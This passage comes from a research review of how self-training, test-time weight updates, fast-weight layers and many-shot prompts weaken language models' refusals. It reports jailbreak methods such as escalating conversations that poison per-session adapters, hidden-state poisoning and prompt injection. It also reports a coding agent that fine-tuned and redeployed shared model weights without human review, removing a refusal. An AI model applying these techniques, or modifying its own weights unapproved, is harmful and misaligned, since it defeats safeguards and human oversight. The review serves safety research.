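Models trained on any of the mixtures did worse at mathematics than models trained with TTRL on mathematics alone. The mixed training ran for 350 steps instead of 250 so that the models would train on a similar amount of mathematics.

| Model | Before TTRL | Maths alone | With harmful prompts | With harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% | 14.4% |
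| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% | 33.7% |
| Llama 1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% | 9.5% |

The Qwen models kept part of their gains. With harmful prompts in the mixture, the Llama models finished below their starting accuracy in eight of nine runs. The size of Llama 8B's loss is uncertain because the study reports its accuracy after training on maths alone as 14.0% in one comparison and 11.0% in another. The joint prompts did the most damage to Qwen2.5 1.5B, which ended at 19.1%, and left Llama 8B at 3.3%.

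He, Zuo and colleagues call test-time training a safe application of self-generated rewards, but by "safe" they mean that it doesn't ruin the model's reasoning. Their 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model stayed stable when trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, and collapsed with 512 or more. Khattar and colleagues' mixtures held only about 130 prompts, so a small training set evidently doesn't protect a model when the prompts are of different kinds. He, Zuo and colleagues also found Llama models less stable than Qwen models under majority voting, which matches the larger losses in the table.

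Khattar and colleagues trained without a penalty for drift, which may have made the losses worse. Shen and colleagues varied such a penalty while training models to prefer their own low-entropy answers. With the penalty at a tenth of its normal strength, harmful answers became slightly rarer, but scores fell by 5.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 3.7 points on a programming test. Repeating Khattar and colleagues' runs with a penalty would show how much of the damage it prevents. A penalty may only delay the problem. He, Zuo and colleagues tuned theirs along with other settings, and nearly every version of their long runs eventually got worse.

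### Other self-generated rewards

Shen and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can strengthen its own refusals. They trained four chat models on 15,000 unlabelled prompts from a safety dataset, rewarding each answer for low entropy. The models' attack success rates, averaged over 20 kinds of jailbreak, started between 4% and 17% and fell to 1.3% or less. Scores on a standard maths test changed by no more than about two points. Controls on Llama-3.1-8B indicate that the low-entropy reward caused the drop, since random rewards left the attack success rate near its starting 16% and rewarding high entropy raised it to 28%. With longer training, however, the models began to refuse some harmless questions.

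Those models already refused most jailbreaks, so their most confident answers were mostly refusals. The same reward might strengthen compliance in models, or on prompts, where the most confident answer is harmful.

Self-training can also weaken safety when nobody supplies a harmful prompt. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model learns by solving coding tasks it writes for itself. The reward comes from running the code rather than from a vote. Safety scores fell in all four models, which had 7 or 14 billion weights. When the team repeated the training on two of them and tested every ten steps, scores declined gradually over 200 steps. The models started from base and coding versions of Qwen2.5, which have had less safety training than the chat models in the other studies.

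## Updates that last through a conversation or an agent's working life

Test-time reinforcement learning keeps its updates from one question to the next, but the operator usually collects the questions beforehand. If a chat service updates its model after every message, the user supplies the training text during the conversation. Feng and colleagues studied this in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, comparing the updated model with a control whose weights stayed fixed and which received the same user messages.

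### Every message is also training data

The service gives each session its own adapter, which has no effect at the start. At turn t it first replies and then updates:

r_t ~ p(· | C_t, q_t; θ, φ_(t−1))

φ_t = U(φ_(t−1), q_t)

Here q_t is the user's message, r_t the reply, C_t the conversation so far, θ the original weights, φ the adapter and U the update rule. A message can affect later replies both by staying in the conversation, which the model rereads, and by changing the adapter. In the frozen control, it can affect them only through the conversation.

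For U, the team used Hu and colleagues' method, TLM, with one gradient step after each reply and more weight on messages the model predicted poorly. The loss covers only the user's words, so the model never trains on its own replies. It also doesn't train on the final harmful request, because an update after the last reply couldn't affect any of the replies.

An attacker needs only ordinary access to the chat. The fine-tuning attacks described earlier require a service that accepts training files, and Antonelli and colleagues' strongest attacks require one that trains on answers the attacker has written. In this attack, the attacker chooses the messages and their order, and knows that the service learns during a session but not how it learns. The service deletes the adapter when the session ends, so the attack affects only the attacker's own conversation.

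### Twelve turns towards a harmful request

The experiment used 100 conversations, one for each harmful request in JailbreakBench. Each conversation opened with a harmless request on the same subject and moved in small steps to the harmful one at turn twelve. Jailbreak researchers already knew that this kind of escalation works on fixed weights. Attackers normally adjust their messages to the replies they get, but Feng and colleagues had another language model write the user's messages in advance so that the updating and frozen sessions would receive identical ones. The model's replies could still differ between the two, and the comparison includes any effect of those differences.

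A judge model scored the final reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. The judge agreed with human labels on 96% of 200 replies, and in all eight disagreements it marked a harmless reply as harmful. Its instructions were to give irrelevant replies the lowest score, which should reduce the number of broken answers counted as compliance.

In the table, the attack success rate (ASR) is based on one reply to each request, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. ASR@10 is based on ten more replies to each request, generated with the usual randomness.

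| Model | ASR, frozen | ASR, updating | ASR@10, frozen | ASR@10, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |
| Average | 34.25% | 47.25% | 43.75% | 66% |

Updating raised ASR, the share of all samples that complied, from 32% to 45% on average, and raised ASR@10 by 22.25 percentage points. The ten samples all continue the same conversation with the same adapter, so ASR@10 measures repeated attempts at the last reply, not ten fresh conversations.

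Both rates rose in all four models, though the smallest rise, from 13 to 23 requests out of 100 for Gemma, would be weak evidence by itself. ASR@10 more than doubled in Llama and Gemma, which had resisted the frozen conversations best.

The successes vary in seriousness. In one published example, the user asked for social-media posts claiming that global warming is a hoax. The frozen model offered a balanced thread instead and scored 2. The updated model wrote the posts, added a note that they weren't meant to be accurate, and scored 8.

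TLM's rule for skipping well-predicted messages didn't help against the attack. At the threshold that Hu and colleagues recommend, the service skipped at most 2% of the messages for any model, and the success rates changed by no more than 4 points.

### Which text does the damage

Feng and colleagues tested whether the content of the messages matters by keeping the escalating conversations but training the adapter on text that never appeared in them. A comparison with a frozen model doesn't test this, because almost any training might slightly disturb a model's refusals. The table shows ASR@10.

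| Text used for the updates | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 67% | 69% | 20% | 19% | 44% |
| The user's own messages | 85% | 85% | 51% | 43% | 66% |
| Harmless text, same topic | 64% | 66% | 30% | 14% | 44% |
| Harmful text, another topic | 72% | 74% | 26% | 21% | 48% |
| Harmless text, unrelated | 67% | 58% | 21% | 28% | 44% |

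With either kind of harmless text, the average was the same as with no updates. Individual models' scores moved up or down by as much as 11 points, which suggests how noisy these figures are. Harmful text on another topic raised ASR@10 in all four models, but only by 2 to 6 points. Training on harmful messages may have a small general effect, but most of the rise required text that was both harmful and about the subject of the final request.

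The order of the messages affected how well the conversation worked by itself much more than it affected how much updating added. When the team shuffled the first eleven messages, the average ASR@10 of the frozen models fell from 44% to 27%, presumably because the conversation no longer led up to the request. Updating still added 19 points. This is roughly what the gradient account predicts, because it adds up the effects of the updates and a sum doesn't depend on order. Reversing the messages cut the frozen average further, to 18%, and updating then added only 9 points. A reversed conversation begins with its most harmful messages, so the model may have refused early and kept refusing.

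Earlier refusals may also explain why repeating the harmful request itself for twelve turns had almost no effect except in Llama. That conversation would fill up with refusals, whatever the adapter had learned. Another possible explanation is that TLM gives less weight to text the model has learned to predict well, so the model would learn less from later repetitions. Testing the resulting adapters without the conversation in context would help separate these explanations.

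Two other kinds of conversation showed no consistent rise. In one, the user asks for something harmless, has the model adapt its answer to other harmless subjects, and brings in the harmful subject only in the fifth and last message. Updating changed ASR@10 by −16 to +4 points. In the other, called ActorBreaker, the user approaches a harmful subject through innocent-looking questions about someone or something connected with it. Across 200 such conversations, updating changed every measure by 2.5 points or less in all four models.

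Feng and colleagues take these results as further evidence that the training text must contain the harmful content. That is plausible, but some of the difference could come from the smaller number of updates. These five-turn conversations had only four, compared with eleven in the main experiment.

An attacker could do about as well or better against either model without weight updates, by choosing a different kind of conversation. With fixed weights, Gemma reached an ASR@10 of 64% in the conversations that change subject at the end, compared with 43% when escalation and updates were combined. Llama reached 49% with fixed weights in the conversations that change subject, compared with 51% with escalation and updates.

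### The conversation and the adapter, taken apart

Because the updates also change the model's replies, a rise in attack success at turn twelve could come from the adapter or from the transcript. Feng and colleagues separated these effects in Qwen3-8B by testing each conversation history with each state of the weights. They also sent the final request with no history. Each cell gives ASR and then ASR@10. These runs used the higher threshold for skipping messages, so the figures differ slightly from those in the first table.

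| History before the final request | Original weights | Weights with the trained adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |
| From the frozen session | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the updating session | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |

With no conversation history and the original weights, Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1%. Adding the conversation alone raised it to 59%, while adding the adapter alone raised it to only 8%. Most of the absolute success therefore came from the conversation.

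The top row also gives the clearest evidence that the weights had changed in a way that affected safety. Its two cells differ only in the adapter, and ASR@10 rose from 5% to 35%. A service that started a new chat but kept a user's adapter would create much the same conditions as in the top right-hand cell. The user would lose the earlier conversation but still benefit from the training.

The other two rows show that part of the adapter's effect was indirect. Going from a fully frozen session to a fully updating one raised ASR@10 by 18 points. Swapping only the adapter raised it by 4 points, and swapping only the history raised it by 13. The updates had evidently led the model to write earlier replies that made the final request easier to fulfil, and those replies still had this effect when the team removed the adapter. In the single-reply figures, by contrast, the adapter alone added 7 points,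 the history alone 1 and the two together 14. The exact split is uncertain because each point is one request, and it comes from one model.

A provider that noticed an attack partway through a session would therefore have to deal with the transcript as well as reset the weights. On these figures, resetting the adapter before the last turn would lower ASR@10 only from 85% to 80%.

### Why the damage stayed with one request

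The trained adapters had little effect on other harmful requests. With no conversation history, an adapter gave a harmful answer to the final request of its own conversation 8% of the time and to those of the other 99 conversations only 2.1% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model. By contrast, when Antonelli and colleagues trained models on example pairs from one category of harm, the models usually began complying with harmful requests in every category.

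The most likely reason is that the models learned to write different things. The answers in example pairs begin by agreeing to help in similar ways, whatever the request is about, and safety training mostly changes how answers begin. Making a model more likely to agree to five harmful requests therefore makes it more likely to agree to many others.

In Feng and colleagues' experiment, all the text the model learned to predict came from the user. An update could therefore change the model's answers only indirectly, through weights the model uses both to predict a question and to answer it. Hu and colleagues expected this kind of transfer when a question and an answer are closely related in meaning. A message about one kind of fraud may make an answer about that fraud more probable, but it has much less in common with an answer about explosives.

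The experiments also differed in how they trained the models. Antonelli and colleagues tuned their training settings to make an attack succeed, and changed all the weights in their tests across categories. Feng and colleagues used the same settings for all four models and trained adapters. The effects of stronger training on questions might spread further. A direct test would repeat the example-pair experiment with the answers left out of the loss and everything else unchanged.

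If this explanation is right, it matters a great deal whether a service trains on the model's replies as well as users' messages. Once the model had complied with a mildly harmful request, its answer would become training text for the next turn, much like an example pair. It also matters whether users share an adapter. After eleven updates on one person's questions, the effect on unrelated harmful requests was about one percentage point, which another user probably wouldn't notice. Thousands of updates from many users could have a larger effect.

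### Agents that train on their own work

An agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, for instance by running programs or operating a computer. Developers have begun building agents that practise on tasks they set themselves and keep the resulting weights. Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when this kind of self-improvement has harmful side effects.

The decline they found in models trained with Absolute Zero might have happened because those models had received little safety training. Two of their other experiments started from models with more post-training. One used AgentGen, in which a model invents simulated environments and planning tasks and then trains on them. After this training, a Llama 3.1 chat model with 70 billion weights scored as less safe on a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

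SEAgent, a computer-use agent with 7 billion weights, picks out the steps where it failed and sets itself tasks of increasing difficulty. After training, it showed unsafe intentions more often in most of the risk categories on RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. It carried out openly harmful or biased instructions that it had refused before training, and clicked on phishing websites that it had avoided.

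Shao and colleagues observed that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. They tried to repair the decline with a short round of safety training at the end, which raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

These experiments compare a model before and after training, so they don't show whether the problem comes from the model generating its own tasks or from any further training on similar tasks. Earlier results on fine-tuning with harmless data suggest that ordinary training could cause some of the same damage. Training the same model for the same number of steps on tasks written by people would help distinguish these explanations.

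*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked three instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, through 500 steps of self-training with two methods, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL. All three models initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and levelled off at around 70% to 75%. Because these models refused reliably at the start, the result is better evidence about deployed assistants than the Absolute Zero runs on base models.

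The paper concludes that the loss is an inherent risk of unconstrained self-evolution. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly calls alignment erosion, the gradual loss of safety through repeated self-training, a "structural consequence" of that process. That goes too far, because Khattar and colleagues' training on mathematics alone left jailbreak success almost unchanged, and Shen and colleagues' self-training reduced it. The tasks and the reward evidently matter. The measures also differ, and a model that stops refusing a request does not necessarily give a harmful answer to it.

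Researchers also disagree about the shape of the decline. The survey cites work on a "tipping process", in which small losses build up unnoticed until safety collapses. In the 500-step runs, safety instead fell fastest at the start and later leveled off. Steady changes inside a model could produce both patterns, because the same shift in the log-odds of complying barely changes how often a model complies if it almost never does, but has a much larger effect if it already complies some of the time. A provider that tests only occasionally could miss either kind of change.

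Many agents also save notes on past tasks, which can affect safety without any change to the weights. *SEABench* (2026) tested agents that improved themselves while their weights stayed fixed. They had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 for the same agents without self-improvement, but they also completed more tasks (47% compared with 36%). For an agent that updates both its weights and its notes, a fair frozen control would therefore keep the notes and switch off only the weight updates.

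### An agent that replaced the model it ran on

In the experiments so far, people decided that the model should learn. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which a coding agent made that decision during routine maintenance.

Irregular used one open model to run both a coding agent and an application that translated plain-language requests into a query language. The two ran as separate copies that loaded the same saved weights. Irregular had invented the query language, so the model couldn't have learned it in training, and the application scored 0% on the test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the application handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, tests,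 training tools and the model's weights, and it could deploy new weights.

A coding agent identified the model it shared with an application as the source of the errors, fine-tuned that model and replaced the old version. The new weights then ran the application and every later copy of the coding agent. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application's own code. Capable models sometimes proposed fine-tuning when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

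Irregular also showed that the new model could absorb sensitive information during training and later reproduce it without access to the original source. In another demonstration, an agent's update removed a learned refusal from the model. Every service and agent that used the shared weights lost the refusal, including those not involved in the repair.

Losing one learned refusal is a much narrower result than the broad declines that the self-training studies measured. The set-up also gave the agent everything it needed, which many organisations would not do. The update was ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow task, which often leaves refusals intact but sometimes weakens them badly.

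The bigger difference from customers' fine-tuning is that no person reviewed the data or the new model. Cursor can test each new version of its model before release, whereas Irregular's agent chose the training data and released the new model as part of a single repair. Irregular points out that training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering work, but together they make a lasting change that nobody separately approved. It recommends rules for when an agent may modify a model and how people evaluate and approve the result.

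*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which a model edits its own weights. Checking only accuracy would be a poor safeguard for such edits, since Arditi and colleagues removed refusals with an edit that barely changed scores on most general tests.

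## Layers built to rewrite themselves as they read

Irregular's agent chose to run an update, and chat services that learn from messages run one after each reply. Architectures with fast weights have no separate update step because they update as they read. No published study appears to have tested whether refusals survive this kind of updating in the main designs, so any answer has to rely on how the layers work and on experiments with related models.

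### How a layer writes and reads

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a TTT layer, whose memory is a small model with weights W. For each token, fixed slow weights turn the token's activations into a key k, a value v and a query q. The key is a label for stored information, the value is the information itself, and the query is the label used to look something up later.

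To write, the layer takes a gradient step on a loss that measures how badly the small model f recalls the value from the key:

ℓ(W; k, v) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

W_new = W_old − η ∇ℓ(W_old; k, v)

To read from its fast weights, the layer computes f(q; W_new) and passes the result to the rest of the network. Ordinary next-token training sets the slow weights beforehand, which determines what kind of information the layer stores from the user's text. The fast weights start at the same values for each new text.

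The simplest small model is a single table of numbers, so that f(k; W) = Wk. The gradient is then 2(Wk − v)kᵀ, and the write becomes

W_new = W_old + 2η (v − W_old k) kᵀ

The bracket is the error in what the layer currently recalls. If the recall is already right, the write changes nothing. If the key has length 1 and η is ½, a single write makes the recall exact. The write also changes what the layer recalls for any other key k′, by

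2η (k · k′) (v − W_old k)

Perpendicular keys have an inner product of zero and don't affect each other. Similar keys do.

### A worked example

Let η be ½ and let the fast weights start at zero. The layer first stores the value (1, 0) under the key (1, 0). The error is (1, 0), so the table becomes

W₁ = [1, 0; 0, 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Reading with the query (1, 0) returns (1, 0), as it should.

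The layer then stores the value (0, 1) under the key (0.8, 0.6), which has an inner product of 0.8 with the first key. For this new key W₁ returns (0.8, 0), so the error is (−0.8, 1), and

W₂ = [0.36, −0.48; 0.8, 0.6]

| Query | Result after the first write | Result after the second write |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.36, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0) | (0, 1) |

The second key now returns exactly the second value, but the first key returns something closer to the second value than to its own. If the second key had been (0, 1), the update would not have changed what the first key returns.

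Some layers don't correct errors this way. Sun and colleagues prove that if every gradient is taken at the starting weights of zero, the layer becomes linear attention, an older design that adds v kᵀ for each token. In the example, the first key would then return (1, 0.8), with the second value added to the first.

Suppose an operator's instructions to a chatbot remain only in fast weights because the conversation has grown too long for the model to reread them. Later text with similar keys could accidentally overwrite part of those instructions. A later request would also have to produce a query close enough to the original key to retrieve them. Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, found that this kind of retrieval can be fragile. They trained an agent with a fast-weight memory to repeat a series of instructions after a delay. It made no mistakes when each instruction had a label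 that reappeared at recall. When the only cue was a signal to begin, it lost 5.6 to 5.8 points on average, compared with 9 for random guessing. They think forgetting is probably the approach's main limitation. The task was a toy one, but a chatbot would also need to retrieve an operator's rules without a matching label.

### What the text can overwrite

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, keep the fast weights in a separate memory module and add momentum and a forgetting gate. In the notation used above, their rule is

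S_t = m_t S_(t−1) − η_t ∇ℓ(W_(t−1); k_t, v_t)

W_t = (1 − α_t) W_(t−1) + S_t

S is a running total of recent steps, so a surprising passage keeps affecting the memory for a while after the model reads it. The gate α makes old writes fade. If α stayed at 0.01, about 37% of a write would remain after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. But the model computes α, m and η from the incoming text, so a user's words influence how fast earlier material fades. An α near 1 clears the memory.

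The rest of a Titans model's weights stay fixed during use, including a set of "persistent" parameters that hold knowledge about the task. The models in the original experiments had at most 760 million weights. *Titans Revisited* (2025) describes the results as difficult to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. *Titan-Llama* (2026) adds external memory modules to an already trained model to replace its long-range attention. This could make safety tests easier, since researchers could start from a model that already refuses harmful requests.

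*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes TTT-E2E, a model whose write rule uses no keys or values. It takes gradient steps on the ordinary next-token loss to update the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a network that process each token separately) in the last quarter of its blocks. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, and the model updates after every 1,000. It also updates while generating, so it trains on its own output once an answer has filled a batch of 1,000 tokens.

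Each updated block also has a second MLP that never changes. Tandon and colleagues call it "safe" storage, by which they mean that it protects knowledge learned in pre-training, and they don't claim that it also protects refusals.

Updating does little to preserve exact details. In tests that hid a number or code in 128,000 tokens of text, TTT-E2E found it 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for a model with the same attention window and no updates, and 64% to 99% for a model with full attention. TTT-E2E still predicted long texts slightly better than the full-attention model, so its fast weights seem to capture the gist of a text but lose exact details. Those details could include an operator's rule stated once at the start of a long session.

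In-Place Test-Time Training, the method that Feng and colleagues applied to existing models, overwrites weights that pre-training has already filled. It changes the last table in the MLPs, one chunk of text at a time:

W_new = W_old + η Σ v_t z_tᵀ

Here z_t holds the MLP's intermediate activations for token t, and v_t is a target computed from nearby tokens, including upcoming ones in the same chunk. Chunks of 512 and 1,024 tokens worked best. The update rule has no error term, so it pushes the output towards the target however far the output already points that way. Repeating the same activations and targets therefore adds the same change again. The weights return to their original values at the end of each document.

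Feng and colleagues tested the method on two Qwen3 base models and Llama-3.1-8B. On a long-context benchmark at 128,000 tokens, the smaller Qwen model scored 77.0%, compared with 74.8% for a version given the same further training without fast weights. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces the target with the activations the model computes after reading the next token. These updates can store more of the information the model has computed about a passage, which might include whether it is harmful.

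### A second network that writes the adapter

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, avoid gradient steps during use altogether. They train a hypernetwork, a network whose output is weights for another network. It reads a document and produces an adapter for a model whose own weights stay fixed. The hypernetwork H learns by minimising

KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) )

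where c is the document, x a question about it and y an answer. The first distribution comes from the model with the document in its prompt, and the second from the model with only the adapter. Training therefore pushes the adapter to have the same effect as reading the document.

Producing an adapter for a small Gemma 2 chat model took less than a second, while the gradient-based alternatives took 40 seconds or more. Without the document in its prompt, the adapted model kept 82.5% of its score on a reading-comprehension test. An operator can store the adapter and use it for as long as the document matters.

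If the imitation were perfect, the adapted model would be exactly as safe as the original model with the same document in its prompt. A document that jailbreaks the model as a prompt should then also jailbreak it as an adapter, but a filter that checks only the later prompt would miss it. Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates" for conversion into adapters, which would stop long conversations from pushing those prompts out of the context. But an adapter that loses some of a document's facts may also lose some of a safety prompt's rules.

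One of their experiments suggests that adapters can carry instructions as well as facts. They gave the hypernetwork a question instead of a document, then showed the adapted model only the document. Its replies contained 59% of the words in the right answers, compared with 19% for the unadapted model given only the question. The hypernetwork managed this despite training only on documents, so an instruction hidden in an uploaded file might also take effect.

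*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. Its hypernetwork was trained to reproduce documents. With the adapters it generates, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without them. The developers describe Internalizer as a basis for further training and have not yet measured its accuracy on real tasks.

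| Design | What changes | What the change is meant to improve | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers (Sun and colleagues) | A small model inside each layer | Recall of values from keys | One text |
| Titans (Behrouz and colleagues) | A separate memory module | Recall of values from keys | Fades at a rate that depends on the text |
| TTT-E2E (Tandon and colleagues) | One MLP in each of the last quarter of blocks | Prediction of the next token | One text |
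| In-Place Test-Time Training (Feng and colleagues) | The last table of existing MLPs | Prediction of upcoming tokens | One document |
| Doc-to-LoRA (Charakorn and colleagues) | An added adapter | Answers without the document in the prompt | As long as the operator keeps it |

### Reasons to expect refusals to survive

Most of what these models learned in safety training stays in place. Titans and Doc-to-LoRA leave all the slow weights untouched, and TTT-E2E changes only some of the MLPs. When a new text begins, the fast weights reset to values the developer has tested, so damage can't build up from one user to the next unless the operator chooses to carry the memory over.

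Some write rules also limit their own effects. With error correction and a suitable learning rate, repeating a passage changes the layer little once it can recall the passage. In Titans, old writes also fade, so a user who wanted to keep a harmful passage in memory would have to keep renewing it. In-Place Test-Time Training has neither limit because it has no error term or forgetting gate.

The best argument for survival is that developers can carry out safety training with updating switched on. Methods that train on users' questions update a model that has never had to work after an update. TTT-E2E's training instead chooses starting weights W₀ that give a low loss after updating:

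L(W₀) = average over t of ℓ_t(W_(t−1))

Ordinary training would use ℓ_t(W₀) in every term. In a small experiment with attention removed, updating a model trained this way barely improved its predictions, while a model trained for updating did almost as well as one with full attention. Training for updating may therefore matter for refusals as well. A developer could put a harmful request late in a long text and train the model to refuse it with whatever fast weights it has by then.

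*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for a different purpose. During post-training, it adds questions about the text, and the gradients from those questions train the slow weights to form a more useful memory. Harmful requests paired with refusals could replace the questions.

### Reasons to expect them to weaken

The write rules optimize recall or prediction, and none of them measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests. They apply equally to a recipe and to a plan for fraud. The user supplies most of the text the layers learn from, and in Titans that text also affects the learning and forgetting rates.

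TTT-E2E trains on its own output whenever it gives a long answer, which could further weaken its safety training. A long answer to one mildly harmful request could affect the model as the example pairs did in Antonelli and colleagues' experiments.

Where the weights change may also matter. Guo and colleagues found that answers switched between refusal and compliance mainly in the final layers, and TTT-E2E updates the final quarter of the network. In-Place Test-Time Training changes tables whose output feeds directly into the activations where Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction. Each token's update to these tables has rank one, as did the edit that removed refusals, but nothing in the method steers the updates towards that edit.

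Keeping weight updates on during safety training may not help if the training conversations are short. TTT-E2E processes its first 1,000 tokens with the starting weights, and In-Place Test-Time Training does the same with its first chunk. A request and refusal of 200 tokens would end before the first update had any effect. The model would then learn to refuse only with its starting weights, and a test of short requests would not show whether it still refuses after an update.

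These arguments suggest that a separate memory that fades and resets is the least likely design to damage refusals. TTT-E2E and In-Place Test-Time Training have more ways to fail because they change the MLPs that produce the answer. They are not necessarily less safe than an ordinary model given the same text, though, since a long harmful text in an ordinary model's context can also weaken its refusals.

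### What experiments on recurrent models add

Simpler relatives of these layers are already in use at scale. Tandon and colleagues note that Kimi Linear, a large Chinese model, uses Gated DeltaNet, which combines the error-correcting write from the worked example with a forgetting gate. Other large models use Mamba, a state-space model. Its memory is a set of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates for each token:

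h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

In Mamba, A_t controls how much of the old state remains, and B_t controls how much of the new token is added. Both depend on the token. Mamba takes no explicit gradient steps, but it still stores information from the text in a fixed-size memory that affects how it processes later tokens.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines refusals in three such models: Falcon-Mamba, the recurrent model RWKV-6, and Zamba2, which mixes Mamba layers with attention. A refusal direction found in an ordinary transformer also controlled refusals in Falcon-Mamba once the researchers mapped it into that model's activations. Removing it there made the model comply with harmful requests, while removing a random direction had far less effect. The results were weaker for RWKV-6 and for the attention part of Zamba2.

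A model whose memory changes with every token can therefore refuse requests, and its refusals seem to work much as they do in other models. The study also found that the refusal direction has to be read from what the current token adds to the state. That is mildly encouraging, because new writes depend on the slow weights as well as on what the memory already holds. But prefix injection, an attack on the opening of the answer, got past Falcon-Mamba's refusals 98.0% of the time. Adding a gate based on the refusal direction cut the rate to 5.0%. These results don't show whether refusals weaken as a long text fills the memory.

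Research on hidden-state poisoning tests what hostile text can do to the memory, but it measures lost information. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) looked for short phrases that make A_t small and so erase what the state held. They gave models a scientific abstract, one of seven such phrases, six unrelated abstracts and then true-or-false questions about the first abstract. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's score fell from 0.24 to an average of 0.09. Five of the seven phrases caused a statistically significant drop.

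SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, stayed at or near 1.0 throughout. Unlike Mamba, it had received instruction training, so the two models differ in more than their memory. Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba layers with attention, was also almost unaffected. Its attention layers can look back at text that the Mamba layers have lost.

Le Mercier and colleagues then tested prompt injection, in which text inside a document is meant to replace the user's task with another. Adding a poisoning-style phrase before the injected task raised the success rate on Jamba from 49% to 74%. The rate rose from 40% to 51% on Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 27% to 17% on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. They took the large rise on Jamba as a sign that a corrupted state makes injection easier. But the phrases also contained a command to ignore earlier instructions, so some of the rise may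 come from Jamba obeying that command.

In *SpectralGuard*, Bonetto (2026) used gradients to find inputs that shrink the largest factor in A_t. When that factor fell from 0.98 to 0.32, accuracy dropped by 42 to 53 percentage points on tests that included recall, mathematics and programming. At a factor of 0.3, only about six millionths of the earlier state remains after ten tokens. Bonetto's monitor, which measures this factor inside the model, achieved an F1 score of 0.96 against ordinary attacks and 0.84 against attackers who tried to evade it. The F1 score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

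Le Mercier and colleagues say poisoning could make a model forget its guardrails, though they did not test this. Rules that exist only in the prompt, such as an operator's ban on discussing certain customers, are the most at risk. A refusal learned in safety training depends on the slow weights, which poisoning does not change. Erasing the memory could sometimes even help, by removing the earlier conversation that had been leading the model towards compliance.

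Researchers could test refusals directly with existing architectures. Feng and colleagues have trained pairs of models on the same text, one with fast weights and one without. Researchers could give both models in a pair the same safety training, then make harmful requests after long harmless passages and after equally long harmful ones. If the harmful passages weakened refusals more in the model with fast weights, that would suggest the weight updates caused the difference.

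## Many-shot jailbreaking and stored text: erosion with the weights fixed

Refusals can also fail in a model whose weights never change, because everything in the context affects what the model writes next. Researchers therefore need to compare any damage from training on a text with the effect of the same text when the model only reads it.

Many-shot jailbreaking resembles training on example pairs, except that the model reads the examples in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) was the founding study. The attack had only just become practical, because the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million over 2023.

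### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

The team generated hundreds of harmful question-and-answer pairs with a model trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a conversation, added the target request and sent everything as a single query. In this form, the attack requires an API that lets the caller write the assistant's earlier turns, which chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not allow.

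Most experiments used Claude 2.0. The table shows how often it gave a harmful answer to requests that break providers' usage policies. The longest of these prompts was nearly 70,000 tokens long.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
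| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

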